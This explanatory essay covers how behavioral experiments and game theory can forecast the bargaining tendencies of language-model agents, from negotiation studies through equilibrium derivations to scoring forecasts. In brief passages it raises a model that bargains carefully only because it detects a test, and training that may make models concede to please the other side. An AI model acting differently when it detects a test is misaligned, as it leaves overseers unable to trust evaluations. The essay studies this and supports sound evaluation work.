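# Behavioral experiments and game theory as evidence about how AI agents will behave

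## What is a disposition, and what two kinds of evidence bear on it?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, making offers or placing orders. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue a document or a conversation. Anyone who gives an agent a job involving money would like to know beforehand how it will bargain, cooperate or compete. There are two ways to find out. One is to run a behavioral experiment, a controlled test in which the agent makes choices while the tester varies the conditions. The other is derivation, which means writing down what the agent would earn from each choice and deducing what an agent with those payoffs should do, without observing any agent. Its methods come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others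 decide.

Suppose a company is about to let a language model negotiate its purchases, and its purchasing manager wants to know whether the agent will concede too much. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart already uses such agents, from the company Pactum, to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

A tester would set up trial negotiations. Liang and Xu ran 9,840, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba playing buyer and seller. The seller's production cost was 30 per unit and the retail price was 60, and only the buyer knew whether demand would be high (80 units on average) or low (40). The two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and got nothing if they failed to agree. In the main block of tests, the researchers varied the demand, who made the first offer, and how much each side lost by delay.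 Each model played each of the sixteen combinations fifteen times. The tester also needs to measure how quickly an agent concedes. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, divide the distance between an agent's first and last offers by the number of offers after the first. A buyer that opens at $40 a unit and reaches $52 four offers later has conceded $3 an offer.

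A theorist would use the same costs and prices to forecast the outcome without running an experiment. The theorist assumes that each side wants as much profit as it can get and values a dollar earned one round later at 90 cents. At any point, a side can then work out what it would get by refusing and waiting, and it should accept any offer worth more than that. Applying this reasoning to the whole game, while allowing for what the buyer's offers reveal about demand, gives a definite forecast. In Liang and Xu's game, the forecast is agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98.

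The manager needs both people. The tester can report a concession of $3 an offer, but to judge whether that is too much, the manager needs the theorist's figure for what a well-played negotiation would have brought in. The theorist, however, makes the same forecast for every model with those payoffs, so the forecast could not have predicted how the models would differ. When models bargained against copies of themselves under a common prompt, the buyer kept an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

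### A tendency under conditions

The manager is asking about a disposition, which is a stable tendency, inferred from behavior, to act in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because fragility concerns what would happen if someone did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simplest analysis, that a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman instead say that a thing is disposed to do M in C when it would do M in a suitable proportion of the specific situations that count as C. Critics object that nobody knows how to measure proportions of an infinite set of possible situations. This is less of a worry for an agent that will negotiate thousands of contracts, since a tester can sample situations like the ones it will meet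 and count how often it does M.

On this account, a single observed choice establishes very little. Text generation in language models usually involves some chance, so the same model with the same prompt may accept a price in one run and refuse it in the next. Suppose an agent accepts a losing contract one time in ten. A single trial will most likely show a refusal. Even with fifteen trials, the number Liang and Xu ran per model in each condition, there is about a one in five chance of seeing only refusals.

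More trials under the same conditions can't show which of those conditions affected an agent's choice, because all of them are present every time. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of agents that buy and sell consumer goods, describes buyers that bargained harder on small budgets. When their budget was at or above the retail price, they tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. A tester who tried only small budgets would have concluded that these agents were tough bargainers in general.

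A claim that a model concedes too much is incomplete unless it states the conditions, and one that is easy to overlook is whether the agent can consult its user. Pan and colleagues varied this over 11,200 runs while keeping the game, the model and the user's preferences the same. Agents with a user present earned their side 13.7% more on average. The gain was about 36% in a plain buying-and-selling game and not significant in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. One of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5, hardly changed on average.

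The final price also may not show how the agent got it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one through persuasion and the other through threats. A tester who records only the discount will treat them as alike, but the supplier will probably see them differently.

Philosophers have described cases in which a thing's behavior does not match its disposition, and some closely resemble problems in testing AI agents. A glass in packing material is still fragile but does not break when struck, because the packing masks its fragility. Similarly, a human who must approve every contract can mask an agent's disposition to accept bad prices, so Liang and Xu left such safeguards out of their tests to observe how agents bargain without them. In another case, a device senses that someone is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live,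 so testing the wire creates the property being tested. A model that bargained carefully only because it detected a test would be a rough equivalent.

A disposition also differs from a capability. More capability is generally better, whereas an agent that gives way too easily loses money and one that never gives way loses the deal. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, who call such tendencies propensities, put this into a formula:

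P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the peak to 1. The first σ approaches zero when the tendency is too weak for the task, and the second when it is too strong. Propensities the researchers estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, which is some evidence that there is something stable to measure. But the researchers had first pushed the models toward one extreme or the other, so it is unclear whether they measured the models' own tendencies or the ones they had induced.

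### Model, instructions or whole agent

The question of who has a disposition rarely comes up with a person, but with a language model there are several candidates. The trained model is a fixed set of numbers. A firm adds written instructions, called the prompt, and software, called a scaffold or harness, that connects the model to tools and manages its work. A tendency to concede might belong to the trained model, to the model with its prompt, or to the whole agent with its tools.

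Instructions can greatly affect how a model behaves. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) combined five language models with five prompted personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 pairs judge one another's answers against a written set of values. The persona accounted for 79% of the variance in scores and the language model for 21%. So something in the model does persist across prompts, but how much probably depends on the prompts. Taoist and corporate personas are very different, and milder instructions might have left the model a larger share of the variance.

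In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the patience level set in each side's prompt explained 90% of the variation their design produced in who got the gains. The firm types in that number, and it matters who writes the prompt. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experimental market, run by Imas and colleagues, in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly.

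Tools change behavior too. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, gave four models the same conflicts between values twice, once as multiple-choice questions and once as tasks to carry out with tools. The models' priorities differed strikingly between the two formats, so a chatbot's questionnaire answers are poor evidence about how the agent will behave. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether capability tests rank the same models in the same order under different scaffolds. Consistency scores ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, though the low figure is very uncertain. The paper recommends testing a model under several scaffolds to learn about the model itself, and counting the scaffold as part of the system to learn about a deployed system. Our purchasing manager should therefore test the exact agent the firm will run, while a developer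 that sells one model to thousands of firms has to look for tendencies that persist across different prompts and software.

Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, discusses an older philosophical version of this puzzle, in which a disc would give a person a sensation of yellow if the two came together. One can credit the disposition to the disc, to the person or to the pair, and in simple cases the choice makes no difference. It matters when the meeting changes one of them, as a prompt may change a model. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that the task preferences of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. Yet a measure trained on the model's internal activity as the assistant still predicted the evil persona's preferences to some degree (0.24), so the two personas share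 some machinery. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider whether a mind, if there is one, would be the model, the model within one conversation, or a persona. We can forecast a purchase without settling that question, but we need to say, for each result, which of these was tested.

### The games

Most experiments use something much simpler than a ten-round supply contract. Five games recur.

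- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator 0.
- In the dictator game, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to another. The other player has no say.
- In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, both get nothing.
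- In the trust game, the first player has $10 and can send any part of it to the second, and the experimenter triples whatever arrives. The second player then decides how much to send back.
- In the public goods game, four players have $10 each and put as much as they like into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each dollar a player puts in brings that player back 50 cents.

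The exact points in the prisoner's dilemma are a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by their order. A player scores highest by defecting alone, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Researchers use the other four games, called social-preference games, to measure concern for others.

Several of these games resemble the manager's problem. An agent deciding how poor an offer to accept rather than walk away with nothing is in the responder's position in the ultimatum game. Paying a supplier in advance is a trust game. Two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma when both would profit from high prices but each is tempted to undercut the other.

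### Internal, external and construct validity

Whether a result in such a game should worry the manager depends on three properties of the test.

Internal validity is the degree to which the thing the tester varied caused the difference in behavior. Pan and colleagues compared agents with and without a user, but the two groups also learned the user's preferences in different ways. Agents without a user read the preferences in their prompt, while agents with a user had to ask for them. The researchers therefore added a condition in which the user was present but sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain in earnings vanished (−0.3%), so the gain came from what users told their agents, not from the users' presence.

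External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. In Pan and colleagues' tests, another language model played the user, and real users may say different things. Liang and Xu say they put a clean comparison with theory ahead of realism. For instance, their buyers had no other supplier to turn to, whereas real buyers often do. Their main patterns held when they took the cost of delay out of the prompt, but that doesn't show the patterns would hold in a real purchasing department.

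Construct validity is how well a test measures the trait it is supposed to measure. In Liang and Xu's data, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest tier never did. The prompt had told every agent to refuse such contracts, so the weak models are more likely to have made arithmetic errors than to have been soft negotiators. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that existing tests often mix up propensity and capability in this way.

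A decent way to separate tendency from ability is to check whether a model can pursue a single goal when asked. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) had models assign workers to tasks while weighing total output against equal pay, and GPT-4o leaned further toward equality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models were effective when asked to pursue one goal alone, so it is reasonable to read the difference as one of tendency rather than ability.

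### Models as subjects and as stand-ins for people

Fish and colleagues study language models "as economic agents in their own right", which is the use of games that concerns the manager. Many other researchers instead use models in the same games as cheap substitutes for human participants. They describe a person to the model (age, gender, education), present the experiment, and ask how that person would respond.

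*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers try to justify using models in place of human participants. They test whether the models' results agree with people's, and the record is mixed. In the largest comparison the paper cites, covering 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where human participants had shown none.

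Any departure from human behavior is an error when a model stands in for people, but when the model will do the bargaining itself, the same departure is a finding, and possibly the one the manager most needs. The literatures on these two uses often share a game and even a model, so it is easy to cite a result from the wrong one. For example, a paper might show that a model playing a 40-year-old teacher returns money in the trust game much as teachers do. That result is evidence about how the model portrays teachers. A separate test is needed to learn how the same model will treat a supplier's advance payment under a firm's own prompt and with access to its accounts.

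## What does game theory predict, and on what assumptions?

The theorist in the purchasing example predicted how long a negotiation would last without having observed one. How much to trust such a prediction depends on the steps of reasoning behind it, which can be worked through by hand for simple games.

A payoff is the money or points a game awards. Utility is whatever a player's choices maximize, if they maximize anything. A strategy is a plan for what a player would do at every point in the game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

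### Splitting a sum of money

Game theorists solve the ultimatum game by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last decision to the first. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this and offers as little as possible. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt assume that the players can divide the sum as finely as they like, so the equilibrium offer is exactly zero. If the smallest unit is a cent, there is also an equilibrium with an offer of one cent.

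Nash equilibrium alone would allow many more outcomes. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under $4 of the $10, and the proposer offers $4. Neither gains by changing only their own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a responder who cared only about money would accept $3 if offered it. Theorists exclude such empty threats by using subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each strategy must be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches.

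Most bargainers can make a counteroffer. *Bargaining with Alternating Offers* (Battigalli, 2023) extends the ultimatum game to two rounds, and then to an unlimited number. Suppose that a dollar earned one round later is again worth 90 cents now to both sides, and that the seller makes the first offer. With two rounds, the buyer makes the final offer and would keep the whole sum. Waiting for that is worth 90% of the sum to the buyer now, so the seller must offer 90% and keeps 10%. With three rounds, the seller makes the final offer, and the same reasoning gives the seller 91%. The seller gets 34% with ten rounds and 69% with eleven, so a theorist who is wrong about the deadline by one round can be badly wrong about the price.

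With no deadline there is no last round to reason back from. But the game looks the same every time a player is about to propose, so let x be the share a proposer gets. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth dx now. The current proposer therefore offers exactly dx and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − dx, so x = 1/(1 + d)

In the bargaining game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analyzed in 1982, if both sides have patience d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 52.6% of the sum and the other side accepts at once. This is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. If the two sides differ in patience, the first proposer's share is (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂), where d₁ is the proposer's patience and d₂ the responder's. A proposer at 0.9 facing a responder at 0.8 gets 71%. A theorist would therefore look first at patience to explain who does well, and patience was also the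 main factor in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Many scholars have looked for a reason for rational players to cooperate anyway. Binmore (2007) argues in *The Origins of Fair Play* that this search is misguided, because the game's payoffs rule out cooperation between rational players.

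If the same two players know they will meet exactly 100 times, both defect in round 100 because there are no later rounds for their choices to affect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too, and so on back to the first round.

The logic is valid, but few people would act on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes a similar game by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces a series of small rivals and can either share each market or start a costly price war. Backward induction implies that the chain always shares, so every rival enters. Selten accepted the argument but said that he would still fight the early rivals if he ran the chain, and that he had met nobody who would do otherwise.

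It is also unclear whether a player whose opponent cooperates in round 1, which the theory rules out, should still expect that opponent to reason backward in round 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann preserves the conclusion by assuming that the players *know* each other to be rational, since knowledge, unlike belief, is not overturned by new evidence. An agent facing an unfamiliar counterpart has only beliefs about whether the counterpart is rational, so it does not meet this assumption.

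The result changes when nobody knows which round will be the last. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Against it, a player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

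d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

The variable d can also be the probability of another round, so players who think they will probably meet again can sustain cooperation without liking or trusting each other. Binmore's example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones without contracts because anyone suspected of cheating permanently loses access to the market.

### Why one player's payoffs change the other's behavior

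In some games, any predictable choice is a mistake. In one such game, two players each press a left or a right button. The matcher wins if they press the same side, and the mismatcher wins otherwise. Martin, Bhui and colleagues used three games of this type in *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014).

Suppose the matcher earns 3 for left-left and 1 for right-right, while the mismatcher earns the same for either mismatch. Let q be how often the mismatcher plays right. The matcher earns 3(1 − q) on average by playing left, and q by playing right. If one of these were larger, the matcher would always choose that side, and the mismatcher could exploit it. So in equilibrium they are equal, which gives q = 3/4. By the same argument, the matcher plays right half the time, because the mismatcher's two prizes are equal.

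If both of the matcher's prizes were 1, each player would be predicted to play right half the time. Tripling the matcher's prize for left-left doesn't change the matcher's predicted behavior, but it raises the mismatcher's predicted rate of playing right from 1/2 to 3/4. If the mismatcher kept playing right half the time, the matcher would always play left for the bigger prize. A mismatcher who noticed would then play right more often, until left was no longer the better choice for the matcher. In Martin and colleagues' three games, the mismatcher's predicted rates were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.80, and chimpanzees came close to all of them.

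The purchasing manager would meet the same structure in auditing. Suppose a supplier gains $100 by padding an invoice but pays a $300 fine if the buyer checks it. A check costs the buyer $10 and recovers the $100 if the invoice was padded. In equilibrium, the buyer checks a quarter of invoices, so the supplier breaks even on padding, and the supplier pads a tenth of them, so the buyer breaks even on checking. If the fine rises to $900, the buyer checks only a tenth of invoices and the supplier pads as often as before. The higher fine doesn't reduce padding because the buyer responds by checking less.

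### Nash's bargaining solution and outside options

Nash also proposed a way to forecast a deal that skips the offers and counteroffers. He listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other agreement should be better for both sides, and players in identical positions should do equally well. The result should not depend on the units in which one measures utility, or on whether agreements that the players would have passed over are available. Only one rule meets them all, which is to pick the agreement that maximizes

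(u₁ − v₁)(u₂ − v₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the two sides get from the deal, and v₁ and v₂ are what they would get without one.

In a simplified version of the supply contract, a unit costs $30 to produce and retails for $60, and utility equals money. If neither side has an alternative, they share the $30 difference equally and the price is $45. If the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere for $40, that alternative would leave it $20 a unit, so only $10 of the $30 remains to be shared. They split that $10 equally, which gives the buyer $25 and the seller $5, and the price falls to $35.

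*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that Rubinstein's game, which models the players' moves, gives essentially the same solution. As d approaches 1, the first proposer's share 1/(1 + d) approaches one half. But the two methods can give different prices when the buyer has an outside option. If the buyer can use the other supplier only by leaving the talks for good, the threat to leave affects the price only when the buyer would gain more by leaving than by staying. A rival price of $50 would leave the buyer $10 a unit, less than the $15 from staying, so the price remains about $45. If the rival charges $40, the seller matches that price and goes no lower. The $35 figure is right if the buyer can keep buying from the rival at $40 while the talks go on. So the theorist has to know each side's alternatives and when it could use them.

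### What has to be true of the players

All of these derivations assume that each player's utility is the payoff the theorist wrote down and that the player picks the best available option. Their other assumptions differ.

| Derivation | What the players must know | What they must believe about each other |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | The proposer must know both sides' payoffs | That the responder will accept a tiny offer |
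| Alternating offers | Both sides' patience, and any deadline | That the other side will reason correctly in every later round |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round | Their own payoffs | Nothing |
| Prisoner's dilemma, known end | Both sides' payoffs and the number of rounds | That the other side will reason backward at every step |
| Prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger | Their own payoffs and the chance of another round | That the other side will cooperate until a defection and then punish it |
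| Matching game | Their own payoffs | The other side's exact rate of playing right |
| Nash's bargaining solution | Both sides' utilities and alternatives | Not specified, because the formula leaves out the process |

Game theory's predictions can fail even in games where a player's best choice doesn't depend on beliefs about what others will do. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is one such game. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in another, an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is best whatever the others bid, because the only effect a lower bid can have is to lose the item at a price worth paying, and the only effect a higher bid can have is to win it for more than it is worth. Over 30 trials each, one model bid its exact value every time and the other did so in 3.3% of trials. The argument for bidding true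 value applied equally to both models but accurately described only one. The other model's bids were usually close, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the errors did little harm.

In harder games, players may be unable to find the best option. Chess has a solution in principle, but no player can compute it. Even perfect reasoners are limited in what they can work out about each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Binmore's argument that if two computer programs each try to predict the other's move before choosing a reply, neither finishes, because each calculation has to wait for the other.

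### Predicting wrongly and permitting almost anything

Grim trigger supports cooperation when players don't know which round will be the last, but similar threats support many other outcomes. The folk theorem, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s, applies to patient players who expect to keep meeting and can observe each other's moves. In Binmore's version, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the minimax payoff is 1.

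Suppose player A defects every other round while player B always cooperates. A averages 4 points a round and B averages 1.5. B would prefer the 3 points a round it would get from full cooperation, but if A would respond to any defection by B with permanent defection, B does best to keep cooperating. This arrangement is an equilibrium, as are full cooperation and defection by both players in every round.

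Game theory can disappoint a forecaster by making a wrong prediction or by allowing too many outcomes. When the players know there are 100 rounds, the theory predicts no cooperation, so a pair that cooperates for 90 rounds shows that the theory or one of its assumptions is wrong. When the players are patient and the game has no known end, the theory is consistent with the pair cooperating, taking turns, or settling into exploitation, so a manager can learn very little from it about what two agents will do.

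Even then, game theory predicts that no player will keep accepting less than 1 point a round. It also rules out steady mutual cooperation when d, the chance of another round, is below 0.5, because no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. A tester could vary d around 0.5 and see whether cooperation changes.

Mailath (1998) observes that the many equilibria of a game often have dramatically different properties, so game theorists must address which one the players will reach. Theorists also disagree about what counts as an equilibrium. For games in which a player's move may reveal information to the other player, Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, could easily name at least ten rival definitions.

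Letting the players talk may not help them coordinate. In the stag hunt, two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. In Binmore's version, a hare hunter earns 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if the other also hunts hare. Each hunter therefore wants the other to go for the stag, whatever their own plans, so a promise to hunt stag is not evidence that they will. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a hare hunter earns 1 either way and gains nothing by lying, so a promise is more believable. Changing one payoff can therefore change how believable a message between agents is.

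### What a failed prediction refutes

Economists have tested the prediction for the ultimatum game on people many times, and it fails. In the studies Fehr and Schmidt collect, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and under 4% were below 20%. Responders often refused low offers. The pattern held in Indonesia with stakes worth three months of the participants' income.

Many experimenters took such results as evidence against subgame perfect equilibrium. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, replies that they had tested several assumptions at once. In Weibull's small version of the game, the proposer can offer only an even split or a 90/10 split, and the responder can refuse only the second. The prediction of an accepted 90/10 offer requires all of the following:

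- The responder prefers 10% to nothing.
- The responder acts on that preference.
- The proposer knows both of these things, or is confident enough of them.
- The proposer prefers 90% to an even split.
- The proposer acts on that knowledge and preference.

If a responder would rather both sides get nothing than accept 10%, the first assumption is false. Subgame perfect equilibrium then predicts that a proposer who knows this will offer an even split, so the result that seemed to refute the theory supports it. A language model told that it will earn points raises the same issue, because its choices may not maximize them.

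This defense is logically sound, but critics say it makes the theory untestable, because its defenders can explain any failed prediction by deciding afterward that the players wanted something else. Binmore says the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma already represent what each player would choose if they knew the other's move, so defection follows by definition. He answers the complaint that this is a tautology by pointing out that 2 + 2 = 4 is also one.

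Measuring utility separately would answer the criticism, but it is hard. An experimenter could offer the responder a choice between 10% and nothing with no proposer involved. But Weibull cites experiments in which refusals depended on what else the proposer could have offered, and a choice without a proposer leaves out that influence. The philosopher Francesco Guala goes further and argues that standard payoffs cannot represent reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, because how kind an act is depends on what the other player could have done instead. If Guala is right, the theory does make a testable claim, and people who reciprocate refute it.

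### Repairing the theory with inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt's repair keeps the assumption that people are rational and changes what they want. With x as a player's own payoff and y as the other player's, utility becomes

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The weight a measures envy, the dislike of being behind. The weight b, which is never larger than a, measures the dislike of being ahead. A responder offered a share s below one half gets s − a(1 − 2s) by accepting and 0 by refusing, and therefore rejects any share below

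a/(1 + 2a)

This threshold is 0.25 when a = 0.5, one third when a = 1, and four ninths when a = 4.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that 30% of people have no envy, 30% have a = 0.5, 30% have a = 1 and 10% have a = 4. A completely selfish proposer who knows this would offer a third of the sum, much more than the one cent of the original derivation, because that offer earns the most on average. An offer of a quarter is accepted by 60% of responders and earns the proposer 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 of the sum on average. An offer of a third is accepted by 90% and earns 0.60. Everyone accepts four ninths, but that offer earns only 0.56.

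The same utilities also explain some very unequal outcomes. When several proposers compete and the responder can take only the highest offer, no single proposer can prevent inequality, so each tries to outbid the rest. The responder should end up with everything, whatever the values of a and b. In experiments with nine proposers, run in four countries, play reached that outcome within about six rounds.

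The dictator game is harder to explain with the formula, which implies that dictators with b above 0.5 give half and those with b below 0.5 give nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% gave something in between. They correctly respond that a curved version of the function would fit, but this is a second adjustment made after seeing the data.

Shaked's *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (2006) argues that the theory is compatible with nearly any behavior until someone fixes the parameters a and b, and that Fehr and Schmidt fixed them knowing the results they wanted to explain. For the 40% of proposers who offer half, the ultimatum data show only that b is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6. Their explanation of one public goods experiment requires b to be at least 0.6 for this group, and their explanation of a market experiment requires it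 to be less than 0.83. In public goods games without punishment, the model implies that almost nobody contributes, and 73% of participants contributed nothing. Fehr and Schmidt call this consistent with most individual choices, while Shaked counts it as a failure.

Fehr and Schmidt described their exercise as a crude first test. They proposed a stricter test, which would estimate a person's weights in one game and use them to predict that person's choices in another. According to Shaked (2005), in *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt later wrote that experiments can now measure preferences rigorously enough to answer the criticism that any behavior can be explained by assuming the right preferences. Shaked also reports that they had conceded by 2006 that individuals' behavior did not fit the theory. In a rejoinder in *Experimental Economics*, Binmore and Shaked maintain that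 the data do not support the claims made for inequity aversion.

The result for competing proposers still holds, and Shaked accepts it, because it doesn't depend on particular values of a and b. To forecast anything else about an AI agent, a theorist would have to start with an experiment. If the agent refused every share below a quarter, the theorist could set a to 0.5 and derive the agent's behavior in other games. That would be a real prediction as long as the theorist didn't adjust a again after seeing the results.

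### Equilibrium by reasoning or by selection

The players' utilities alone do not explain why they would reach an equilibrium. Binmore distinguishes two ways they could reach one, and Weibull traces a similar distinction to Nash's doctoral thesis.

On what Binmore calls the eductive reading, players reach a Nash equilibrium by reasoning. They know the game, know that the others are rational, and deduce what to do, possibly on the first try. On the evolutive reading, they reach it by learning or selection, as strategies that earn more become more common. This process can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, because at any other point somebody could still do better. The players need not understand the game. Martin and colleagues did not tell their players what the opponent earned, so the players could not have deduced the 3/4 rate for the mismatcher and could approach it only by adjusting to what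 the other side did.

The evolutive reading needs repetition and feedback. Even then, the process can stop only at an equilibrium but might never reach one. In the matching game, each side can keep adjusting to the other's latest habit. The economist Robert Sugden adds that habits or rules of thumb are what spread, and that a person acts on many of them together. Each can be good at spreading while the combination serves the person badly, so selection among habits does not guarantee rational people.

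Which reading suits an AI agent depends on how it works. Software that adjusts a price every day based on the previous day's profit is learning in the evolutive sense. A language model that reads the terms of a contract for the first time in its prompt has to reason its way to a good offer. Training has also selected its habits, though not necessarily for profit in negotiations. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training on human approval may favor agreeable answers, and that this could partly explain why models concede too early. If so, selection has fitted the model to a game that rewards pleasing the other side, and the purchasing manager would need a forecast for a different game.

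## How can a theory and an experiment be scored against each other?

Suppose the purchasing agent has an offer from one supplier and is negotiating with another. The manager wants to know how often the agent will accept a worse price than the first supplier offered. A theorist who assumes that the agent maximizes profit predicts that it never will. A tester runs 100 trial negotiations, sees the agent do this in about half of them, and predicts the same rate in real ones. A year later, the company finds from its records that the agent did it in 30% of real negotiations. Both forecasts were wrong, and the manager wants to know which was better.

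### The criterion

Let p be the rate of the behavior in deployment, meaning use by real users or firms with real consequences. The theorist forecasts a rate t, and the theory error is the difference between t and p. The agent's true rate under test conditions is q, and the transfer gap is the difference between q and p. The tester estimates q from n independent choices.

The tester's error therefore has two parts, the transfer gap and the luck of the sample. If we square the error and average it over many imagined repetitions of the test, the two parts simply add up, because the luck averages out to zero. A single yes-or-no choice has variance q(1 − q), and averaging n independent choices divides that by n. So the test is the better predictor when

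(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n < (t − p)²

The right side has no term for luck because the theorist didn't sample anything.

In the example, p = 0.30 and t = 0, so the theory scores 0.09. A test with q = 0.50 and n = 100 scores 0.04 + 0.0025 = 0.0425, less than half as much. Six choices would have been enough to beat the theory. If the trial negotiations had been less lifelike and q had been 0.70, the transfer gap alone would have contributed 0.16, and the test would have scored worse than the theory however large n was. A large enough test beats this theory whenever q is below 0.60.

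A more accurate theory is much harder to beat. If the theorist had predicted 25%, the theory would score 0.0025. A test with q = 0.36 would then lose however many choices it included, and even a perfectly realistic test would need 85 choices to beat the theory.

The forecast that wins this comparison can still be poor. Someone who knew nothing about the agent and guessed 50% would score 0.04, slightly better than the test with 100 choices and much better than the theory. An uninformed guess is therefore worth scoring alongside the theory and the experiment.

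The score also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, though the manager may want to weigh them differently. The theory's forecast of zero would have led the company to launch the agent without safeguards, while the tester's forecast of 50% would have led it to add more safeguards than it needed.

In practice, p is an estimate from a limited number of real cases. The error in that estimate adds the same amount to both methods' scores on average, so it favors neither, but with only a handful of cases the less accurate method can easily score better.

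### Repeated answers to one prompt

It is easy to send a language model the same prompt thousands of times and measure precisely how it responds to that prompt. But the disposition concerns a range of negotiations, and the prompt describes only one, with a particular product, price and supplier. If the agent nearly always gives in to that supplier, repeating the prompt won't show whether it is firmer with others.

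A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. Let r be the share of the variance in a single choice that comes from differences between prompts. With k prompts and m answers to each, the answers are worth

n = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent choices. Take r = 0.2 and a budget of 1,000 answers. If they all come from one prompt, they are worth about 5 independent choices. Ten prompts with 100 answers each are worth about 48, and 1,000 prompts with one answer each are worth the full 1,000. In the example with q = 0.50, a tester who collected 1,000 answers to one prompt would score 0.0902 and lose, narrowly, to a theorist who had never seen the agent.

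The same holds for experiments on people. Manning and Horton (2026) show in *General Social Agents* that once a few people have played each game, the precision of a comparison between two forecasting methods depends mainly on the number of games. They therefore spread 4,500 participants over 1,500 games, about three per game.

### How many observations a theory is worth

Economists had a version of this comparison long before language models. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, complained that experimenters kept asking whether a theory was false, when with enough data any theory that isn't exactly right will fail. They proposed measuring how useful a theory is by its equivalent number of observations, or ENO. This is the number of players one would have to watch before their average predicted the next player as well as the theory does:

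ENO = S² / (M − S²)

S² is the variance among players in the same game, and M is the mean squared distance between the theory's prediction and what individual players did. M includes the variation among players, which no single prediction can remove, so M − S² is the theory's own squared error.

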